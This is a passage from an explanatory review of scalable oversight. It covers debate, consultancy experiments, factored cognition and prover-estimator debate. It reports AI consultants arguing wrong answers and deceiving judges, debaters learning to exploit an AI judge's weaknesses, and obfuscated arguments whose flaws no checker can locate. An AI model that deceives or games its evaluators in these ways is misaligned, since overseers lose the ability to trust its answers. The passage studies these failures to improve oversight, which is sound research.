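Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 studies, most of them of older kinds of AI. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which is usually the case when an evaluator has a knowledge gap.

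The same researchers later built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and adds them to the analysis. Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not measure how well the AI did alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves.

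In experiments where the AI gave an explanation, people improved more over working alone than in experiments where it didn't. This doesn't show that explanations helped them check the AI's work, because if an AI is better than people at a task, an explanation that merely persuades them to agree with it will also raise their scores. The two groups of experiments may have differed in other ways too, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test.

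They also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. An evaluator could let the AI search for possible flaws and then decide which are real, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did. This works only for flaws the evaluator can confirm.

### What an evaluator can check unaided

An explanation is most useful to non-experts when it points them to something they can check without relying on the AI. The critiques in Saunders and colleagues' study often did this, because evaluators had the passage. The story questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment did too. By contrast, people without sources could compare GPT-3.5's explanations of surgery with little except its other replies.

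The table applies this to the earlier examples, with comments that an AI might make about them.

| Comment from an AI | What a non-expert can do |
|---|---|
| "If 1 in 1,000 people have the disease, 99 ill people and 999 healthy people out of 100,000 will test positive." | Look up how common the disease is and do the count |
| "CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin, so blocking it leaves more in the blood." | Look up the enzyme in a drug reference, then follow the reasoning |
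| "BVI noise involves dipole terms, not monopole terms." | Find the words in a textbook, but probably not judge whether they settle the matter |
| "The paragraph is right, because the test is 99% accurate." | Believe it or doubt it |

The comment about warfarin names a fact that a layperson would not have known to look up. If the AI had written that CYP2C9 activates warfarin, the same reference would have exposed the mistake. The comment about helicopter noise also names a fact, but a layperson who found the right page might not understand it, whereas a physics student could probably use the comment. Whether an explanation helps therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the text.

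It is also easier to use an explanation to reject an answer than to approve one. A single confirmed error shows that an answer is flawed, but an answer is right only if every important step is right, including steps that the explanation leaves out. This may partly explain why critiques did better in these studies than explanations that supported an answer. However, the critique studies also gave evaluators the passage or let them run the code, which could account for some of the difference.

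If an AI gives no critique of an answer, the evaluator still can't conclude that the answer has no flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at detecting flawed summaries than at describing the flaws, and that this gap did not clearly shrink as the models grew more capable. An AI may therefore detect a flaw that its critiques never mention, and a non-expert could not ask about a flaw she did not suspect.

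## Does hearing two opposing AIs help a non-expert judge?

Rewarding a second AI for defeating the first in an argument could expose flaws that the first leaves unmentioned. The evaluator would hear both sides and choose between them, like a juror listening to two expert witnesses.

### A novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson with no opinion of her own on a subject can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He listed five sources of evidence that she might have:

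- the arguments the two experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- what qualified people think of each expert, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. A layperson can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. If someone's predictions keep coming true, a layperson can infer that they know something she doesn't.

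Arguments are harder for a novice to use because experts' arguments contain many statements that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she cannot establish whether they are true. She also struggles to tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, so she can seldom justify believing it directly, by seeing that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows. But she may still have indirect evidence. If one expert rebuts every point and the other cannot answer, she can infer that the first probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman warns that this evidence is inconclusive, and that quick, smooth answers may only show practice in debating.

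When the two experts are copies of the same AI, most of these sources disappear. The copies have the same training and track record, and each is rewarded for winning. Asking a third copy may add little. Suppose the first copy is right 75% of the time, and another copy repeats 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. By Goldman's analysis, agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.90, which raises the chance from 75% to only 76%. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's case against counting experts relies on a principle that is not true in general, but this calculation needs no general principle, only the two rates at which the copies agree.

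That leaves the non-expert to judge the arguments themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to settle a disputed question herself, because experts have training she lacks. Supporters of AI debate hope that an opposing AI can narrow the dispute until it depends on something she can check.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs by having them argue in front of a human judge. The simplest version has five steps:

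1. Both AIs receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most useful true information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both AIs to win more often.

Once training is over, a developer can use the answers without holding a debate.

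"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AIs debate where the judge should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might have forgotten about her passport and never have heard of the express service, but she can understand both points once the AIs raise them.

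A debate follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. Irving and colleagues argue that this can be enough if both sides choose their best line, and they illustrate it with counting the prime numbers below a billion. One AI states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points out which. The first AI then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 divisions, only one number is in dispute, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

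The proposal depends on the assumption that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this is true depends on the judge. Suppose she sides with the true answer with probability p when the other AI defends a false one, and two AIs giving the same answer each win half the time. An AI facing a truthful opponent wins with probability 50% if it tells the truth and 1 − p if it lies. An AI facing a lying opponent wins with probability p if it tells the truth and 50% if it lies. In both cases, telling the truth wins more often than lying exactly when p is above 50%.

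A judge who is usually right may still reward lies on questions where she holds a misconception, because p can be below 50% there.

Debate could help her with the screening test paragraph, because an opponent could point out the missing base rate. The debate about the warfarin sentence might depend on what CYP2C9 does to the drug, which a layperson could not work out by careful reasoning alone.

Irving and colleagues also consider a judge who doesn't know the technical terms. Suppose both AIs accept that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. They admit that this may leave readers uneasy, since people may not be good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand. They also warn that some arguments need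 a form of reasoning that the judge lacks, such as probabilistic reasoning.

### Experiments with a hidden story

In 2018, AI systems were worse than people at most tasks, so researchers could not easily test debate with AIs more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge could not see. In their own test, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two AIs that could see the whole image argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal.

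Most experiments with human judges have used questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for opposing answers. Neither one round of argument nor two significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

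*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let debaters argue at greater length. The study recruited 19 people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but could question the debaters. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters and quote up to 250 from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round.

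The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argued for a randomly chosen answer. The consultant therefore defended the wrong answer half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. After three rounds, a human judge from a group of 21 chose an answer. The main test had 47 questions and 953 verdicts.

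| Who argued | Judges' accuracy after debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

On a separate set of questions, Khan and colleagues' judges scored 60% without seeing any arguments.

The earlier GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. As a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, it deceived judges 13% of the time, while human consultants did so 40% of the time.

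Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. One would expect this if refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least on questions about a story the debaters can quote.

### What the judges lacked

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the judges in these experiments differed from the debaters only in having less information. The researchers chose questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so a judge who was allowed to read the story would have needed no special training to answer them.

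Quotations closed much of this gap. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the arguments, their AI judge became less accurate. It was more accurate with the quotations alone than with both. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers expect that without checked evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

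A layperson can usually understand a quotation from a story, but might not understand a technical source well enough to settle a dispute with it.

Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A debater who knows the story can bring up that evidence without being asked. Evaluators who lack background knowledge also often don't know what to ask, so an opponent could help them in the same way, provided they understand what it says.

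Kenton and colleagues tested debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with weaker AI models as judges. When only the debaters could see an article, most judges did better with debate than without help, but they did better still when they could read the article themselves. Debate helped much less on questions in mathematics, science and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. It raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. These judges were trained on far more science than most laypeople have read, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

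### What debate is compared with

Debate beat consultancy in all of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, but they say consultancy is probably a weak baseline. A judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%, because the researchers have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this design to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. They note that a real model may be right more often.

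Their own results show how much this matters. Judges were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. Since they averaged 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the correct one. If a consultant is right on a share c of questions, judges should therefore score

0.88c + 0.60(1 − c).

Judges advised by a consultant would match debate's 84% accuracy if the consultant were right about 86% of the time. If the consultant were right 95% of the time, judges would score about 87%.

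For training, the kind of error matters as well as overall accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. At the rates above, judges would accept 20 of the wrong answers (40%) after a consultancy and 8 (16%) after a debate. They would also reject more correct answers after a debate, about 152 compared with 114. Debate's lower false positive rate doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong, but the calculation assumes that a model's own mistakes are no harder to spot than wrong answers assigned at random.

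Kenton and colleagues tested a more realistic version in which the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. With a single consultant, the AI judges were about equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong, so their approval was almost no evidence that it was right. When an opponent also argued, the judges accepted somewhat fewer right answers but caught many more wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 critique by Sudhir and colleagues, who object to assigned consultancy as a benchmark and propose measuring how well a set-up rewards truth-telling over deception.

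### Debates without a hidden text

In Recchia and colleagues' study of law, surgery and Lojban, reading an argument for each side did not significantly increase what people gained from talking to the AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested full debates on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

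Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change was not statistically significant.

The percentages for debate mean that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. A final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, which would produce a score at least that high about one time in eleven. If the debate had only made people doubt their false beliefs and guess, accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%. The people who had a consultant started near 50%, so they could not have improved in this way.

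The evidence from another group is stronger. These participants also read a debate alone before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. Across both groups, about 61% chose the true statement after the debate, which would be unlikely if they were all guessing. The discussion that followed did not improve accuracy, but combining separate verdicts, with more weight for confident judges, gave the right answer 65.3% of the time.

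Debate therefore seems to help people somewhat on unfamiliar subjects, though far less than it helped judges who could see quotations from a story. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the quotations.

Even Carro and colleagues' participants may have lacked access to information more than background knowledge. One of their questions is whether an aircraft accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who knows no aeronautics could answer this with an encyclopedia, so this is an access gap. A question about why mirror-image bacteria might escape the immune system would better test a knowledge gap.

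*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) examined how well people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Their difficulty was often that they held firm opinions, not that they couldn't follow the subject. With debate, they were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated such people scored 78.5%.

None of these experiments trained the debaters on the human judges' verdicts, although debate was originally proposed as a training method. Researchers have begun to do this with AI judges. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which training through debate made a model more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a form of debate closer to ordinary rating, in which the judge sees a problem, one proposed answer and a critic's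 view of that answer.

### Questions with a known chance of catching an error

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) return to a single AI and ask when a person's questions can justify accepting its claim. They borrow the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, where a weak checker questions a powerful party it doesn't trust. In each round, the person chooses something to check and the AI supplies the details. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out.

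Zhang and colleagues prove that this can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below any chosen level, whatever the AI writes. The proof requires known limits on how often a single check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. Some mathematical tasks provide the first limit. For example, a standard random test of whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly misses a wrong result at most half the time. If the person makes no mistakes, five such tests all miss it at most 1/32 of the time, or about 3%.

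More checks also create more chances to reject a true claim. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and the AI always answers adequately, she is guaranteed only about a 77% chance of accepting a true claim after five checks. Zhang and colleagues have tested the approach only in simulations, with another AI in place of the person. The answers this AI accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

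A judge who doesn't know where to look can check items at random, but this works only if someone has already listed everything that needs checking. In one example, a conference schedule must meet a fixed list of 20 requirements. If it breaks any of them, checking one at random exposes a conflict at least 5% of the time. The screening paragraph has no such list, and a person who checked its statements at random would never discover that the base rate is missing.

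## Does breaking a text into small steps remove the need for expertise?

In a debate, two AIs narrow a dispute to one point for the evaluator to settle. A developer could instead split the whole text into small questions and give each one to a different person. This method, called decomposition, might let people who don't know a subject together check a text that none of them could check alone.

### The case for small steps

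Ought, a research organisation, spent several years on factored cognition. Its introduction to the idea, *Factored Cognition*, begins with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics she has never heard of. She probably can't learn enough in that time. But suppose she can give up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who each do 15 minutes of work but return their answers instantly. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, these further copies contribute about 2,500 hours of work, more than most people work in a year.

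However, none of these helpers spends more than 15 minutes on the subject. Someone who studies physics for a year can use what she learned in the first month to understand the material in the tenth. The helpers can pass on what they learn only in written answers, which another newcomer must understand within minutes.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification:

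1. A person receives a question and asks an AI several smaller questions that would help to answer it.
2. The AI answers them, and the person combines its answers into one.
3. The AI learns to predict the combined answer directly from the original question.
4. The person and the improved AI repeat the process with harder questions.

At first the AI's answers are useless, and the person can answer only simple questions. Once the AI has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. If all goes well, the final AI approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of the person. She could also find the main risks in a hundred-page design document without reading it all, by asking the AI questions that each depend on a smaller part of it.

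Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a computer program in place of the person. In one task, the AI received a rule that moves each number from 1 to 64 to a new position, and had to work out where a number would end up after up to 64 moves. Such questions are easy to split, because 64 moves are the same as 32 moves followed by another 32. The AI learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas the AI trained on answers needed tens of millions of them. But the researchers had themselves written the rules for splitting the questions, and they say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

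*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, then to which version of that library the company runs. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program. This example shows the strongest case for decomposition, which is that a text may be far too difficult for an evaluator as a whole and still depend on a fact she can easily check.

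### Can people find the right steps?

Critics of factored cognition doubt that people can split most problems well. Companies and government departments already divide work among people who each see only part of it, and these organizations often work badly. The critics think that good ways to divide a new problem are rare, and that finding one is often the hardest part of the job.

Supporters of decomposition can reply that large companies achieve things no individual could. The critics accept that some problems split well, and give assembly lines as an example. They object to relying on decomposition for everything, because the method fails if there is even one essential piece that nobody can split.

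Another reply is that copies of one helper would share a goal, unlike employees, who have conflicting interests. A developer could also work out careful rules for cooperation once and give them to every copy. The critics answer that even small companies whose staff trust one another struggle to coordinate. They also expect persuasive mistakes to spread, since each helper passes on whatever she finds convincing.

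Both sides argue mainly from experience of organisations and from economic theory, and much of their dispute is about solving problems from scratch. An evaluator has an easier job, because the text already exists and often comes in steps. But she still faces a problem the critics raise, which is that people without some knowledge of a subject struggle to tell who has answered a specialised question well. Making the question smaller doesn't necessarily change that.

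### Judging one step each

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step of it. For each of 51 film reviews, one participant read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. They then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from smaller claims and quotations. Someone else who had read the review added quotations to undermine the case. The result was a claim tree, with the main claim at the top, the smaller claims below it and the quotations at the bottom.

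The judges had not read the review. Some saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. One weak step was enough for a claim to fail. Ought analysed 49 trees of about four steps each, and at least four people judged each step.

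The researchers turned the judges' percentages into verdicts by choosing which estimate to use for each step, such as the median or one of the lowest, and how high it had to be for the step to pass. They chose these settings after seeing the data, separately for each version of the task, and looked for ones that let few false claims through. The table shows the results with the best settings. The first two rows cover all 51 claims and the last covers 49.

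| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| The main claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| One step of the full tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The accuracy of 0.69 is probably too optimistic, because the researchers tuned the settings on the same claims they used to measure it. Those settings passed a step if nearly the lowest of the judges' estimates was above 23%, so one very sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. When the researchers used the median estimate and required 75%, accuracy fell to 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

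The judges did better with quotations than without. But only the comparison between the last two rows tests decomposition, and those rows differ by about one claim of each kind. Ought acknowledges that the results don't show whether the full tree was better than a single step with quotations.

To study the mistakes, the researchers used a middling setting that let through nine false claims. In eight of them, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but nothing showed that the politics caused this excitement. The reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opponent could answer only with quotations, so it could not point out that evidence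 was missing.

Individual steps were also too complex in eight of the nine cases. Another false claim was that a film was about high school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The evidence of their age was scattered through the review, so the opponent could not fit it into a short quotation.

In the same setting, 12 true claims were rejected, half of them because the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, one review praised a film by describing the small humiliations of its heroine's life, but no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality.

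These judges couldn't see the full review, and reading it would have prevented many of their mistakes. The experiment shows what people lose when they see only fragments of a text, but it provides little evidence about whether fragments help people who lack background knowledge. Ought hoped that judges could eventually spot-check experts' arguments in subjects they didn't know at all.

### A step that isn't there

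The paragraph about the 99% accurate test contains the kind of omission that the film judges missed. Written as a claim tree, it has three steps.

| Step | What a judge needs | Likely verdict of a careful non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| The test detects 99% of people who have the disease | The manufacturer's leaflet | Sound |
| The test clears 99% of people who don't | The manufacturer's leaflet | Sound |
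| If so, a positive result means a 99% chance of illness | Knowledge that the chance depends on how common the disease is | Sound |

The base rate is not a step in this tree, so nobody is assigned to check it. Only the judge of the third step could reject the paragraph, and she would need the same knowledge to do that as to judge the whole.

Someone who knows about base rates could choose different steps, such as calculating how many ill people and how many healthy people test positive. A layperson with a calculator and a figure for how common the disease is could check each step, but choosing the steps would still take expertise. If the AI that wrote the paragraph also chooses the steps, it will probably leave out the base rate again.

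Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found a related problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading when taken together. The researchers added a question to each round about which answer was better, given all the claims so far, and the honest debater could choose to pursue it. An opponent who knows about base rates, for example, could object there, but a judge who knows nothing about them would still have to understand the objection.

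Breaking a text into steps could still save an expert's time. If someone else can confirm the first two steps, a statistician can check only the third instead of spending ten minutes on the whole leaflet. But someone has to realise that the third step needs a statistician, even though it looks no more technical than the others.

### How errors add up

Every extra step is also another opportunity to make a mistake. If one weak step sinks an argument, a sound argument survives only when the judges accept every step. Suppose they wrongly reject 5% of sound steps, independently of one another. A sound argument of 20 steps then survives with probability

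0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose that one of the 20 steps is flawed, and that judges catch a flawed step 70% of the time. The argument survives if they miss the flaw and accept the other 19 steps, which has probability

0.30 × 0.95^19 ≈ 0.11.

If half of all arguments are sound and the rest have one flaw, an argument that survives is sound about 76% of the time. Adding sound steps to both kinds of argument doesn't change that figure, because it lowers their chances of surviving by the same factor. But it does mean that more sound arguments are rejected, and with 50 steps only about 8% of them would survive.

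A developer can reduce the waste by having three people judge each step and following the majority. About 86% of sound 20-step arguments then pass, along with about 19% of flawed ones, so about 82% of those that pass are sound. Each argument takes 60 judgements instead of 20.

These gains depend on the judges' ability to recognise the flaw. If the flaw rests on a misconception, each judge might reject the flawed step only 5% of the time, no more often than she rejects a sound one. Half of the surviving arguments would then be sound, the same share as before checking, whether each step had one judge or three.

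### Checking single facts

A simpler form of decomposition splits an answer into short factual statements. An evaluator compares each statement with a reference work and reports the share that the reference supports. She doesn't have to follow the argument, so the method can help someone who knows little about the subject.

Breaking a text into small steps works well on the sentence about warfarin. Two of the statements in that sentence are that fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9 and that a patient on warfarin who starts taking fluconazole will need more warfarin. A good drug reference supports the first and contradicts the second, so the evaluator can mark the second as false without learning what the enzyme does.

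The screening paragraph is harder to check in this way because its conclusion is probably not in the leaflet. Even a strict evaluator could mark the conclusion only as unsupported, not as false.

Scoring a text by the share of its statements that are correct treats every error alike. If an answer contains 19 correct statements about warfarin's history and chemistry and one dangerous dose, it scores 95%. A rule that rejects any answer with an error would reject this one, but it would also reject an answer that only gets the year of the drug's approval wrong. Professional translators avoid this problem by deducting more points for major errors than for minor ones. To do the same for medical answers, an evaluator needs to know which errors could harm a patient.

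Splitting sentences can change their meaning too. "The drug is safe for adults who do not take warfarin" might become "The drug is safe", which is a different and probably false claim. A list of the statements in an answer also doesn't include what the answer left out, so an answer with the right dose but no warning about bleeding could get full marks. Xu and colleagues' crowd workers, who mostly checked statements against sources, based fewer of their choices on completeness than the experts did.

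### Flaws that nobody can locate

An expert could point to the flaw in each of these texts. But Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", in which neither debater can find the flaw, although both know that the conclusion is wrong.

Their simplest example is about prime numbers. Mathematicians can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. This calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. More reliable tests work quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits, but no one knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

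Suppose two AIs debate whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, has any smaller factors. The dishonest one says that it has none, and gives two claims in support:

1. There is no factor below a certain number X.
2. There is no factor above X.

The honest AI has run a test showing that at least one of these claims is false. It can't identify which, because if it could reliably choose the right half each time, it could find the factors. Dividing each range into smaller ranges doesn't help. Almost any small range the judge picks contains no factors, so the dishonest argument passes nearly every check.

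The honest AI can offer a proof that its test is reliable, but the dishonest one can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then faces two long arguments. For each argument, one AI defends it, the other claims it contains an error but can't locate it, and the steps the judge checks seem fine.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest AI could probably persuade the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They found the problem harder to dismiss in debates about physics, where they saw no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. They also note that mathematicians have believed incorrect proofs for years.

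A judge can still check steps at random, but how much this helps depends on how many errors the argument can survive. If a single flaw among 1,000 steps would ruin it, checking 20 steps finds the flaw 2% of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, checking 20 steps in a failed argument finds an error about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore think that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they expect many important decisions to rest on arguments that are neither.

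### Reasons that don't fit into simple steps

Barnes and Christiano also describe a problem that arises even when everyone is honest. They think experts are justified in being 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify at every step. Experts have concepts that shorten their arguments, but they may trust those concepts because of long experience that they can't easily turn into a chain of reasons. A pharmacist who remembers "fluconazole raises warfarin levels" as one chunk can use it in a second, but a layperson needs an account of enzymes, clotting and the studies behind both to check it.

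Researchers who wrote out two honest arguments about physics questions had around 30 claims in each after completing less than half of the tree of claims. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about an individual claim, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. Even that confidence would leave plenty of doubt about the whole argument. If an argument needs 60 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 60 are right is only about 55%.

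*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI systems. A model may answer a question in a few steps by using shortcuts it learned in training. A version of the answer that uses only steps people can judge might be as long as the model's entire training data, too long for even the AI to write out.

Debaters could try to expand only the part in dispute. Suppose an AI's reasoning takes 1,000 steps and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. If an opponent can name the faulty step, the AI has to write only about 2,000 steps, the original 1,000 plus the 1,000 that explain the faulty one. If the argument is obfuscated, the opponent can't name the faulty step and may have to examine the explanations of all 1,000, which brings the length back to about a million steps.

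### Rewarding honest uncertainty

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that an honest AI doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One AI, the prover, supports its answer to a question with several subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach a question that a person can judge. In each round, the prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

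Take a short version in which the prover gives ten subclaims that a person can judge directly. One is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If the subclaim is true, as it is nine times out of ten, the prover gains 0.1. If it is false, the prover loses 0.9. On average this round earns it

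0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A prover that knows all ten subclaims are true gains 0.1 every time. The estimator can therefore protect itself against an obfuscated argument by expressing reasonable doubt, but a prover that knows the answers can still profit if the estimator doubts too much.

The full theorem, which covers several rounds, depends on an argument's stability, meaning how well its conclusion survives small errors in the subclaims. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, so a lower ρ is better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug remains true unless a quarter of the favourable ones are wrong, which gives ρ = 4. If an argument needs all of its 20 subclaims to hold,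 ρ is 20, so a 1% chance of error in each could produce a 20% chance of a wrong conclusion.

For a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest prover can earn an average of at least

1 / ρ^(d + 1),

whatever the estimator does, provided that it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable enough. If a prover gives the right answer only some of the time, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

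(share of right answers) / ρ^(d + 1) + η,

where η is a margin that more computation can shrink. If η is small, the prover therefore does best when it answers correctly as often as it can.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. The number needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is on the order of 64 debates for ρ = 4 and 8,000 for ρ = 20. The method may also reject a correct answer if the only available argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. They suggest that the method may suit conclusions drawn from many uncertain pieces of evidence better than mathematical proofs, in which every step matters.

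The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it requires the true answers, so the proof doesn't show that training would produce one. Its limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average, not for every debate. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers corrected the error. The researchers leave experiments with language models to future work.

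The theorem also assumes that the person's final judgement is correct, and this assumption matters most when the evaluator has a knowledge gap. Suppose the last question is whether a positive result on a 99% accurate test means a 99% chance of illness, and the person wrongly says yes. An estimator that correctly gave the claim a low probability would lose points, and a prover that endorsed it would gain them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they would like later methods to solve.

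## Can experts or automatic checks supply the missing knowledge?

A statistician would not have given that wrong answer about the 99% accurate test, so the obvious remedy is to hire experts. But they are scarce and expensive, so a developer may hope that a capable non-expert with a search engine can do the same work.

### What searching cannot replace

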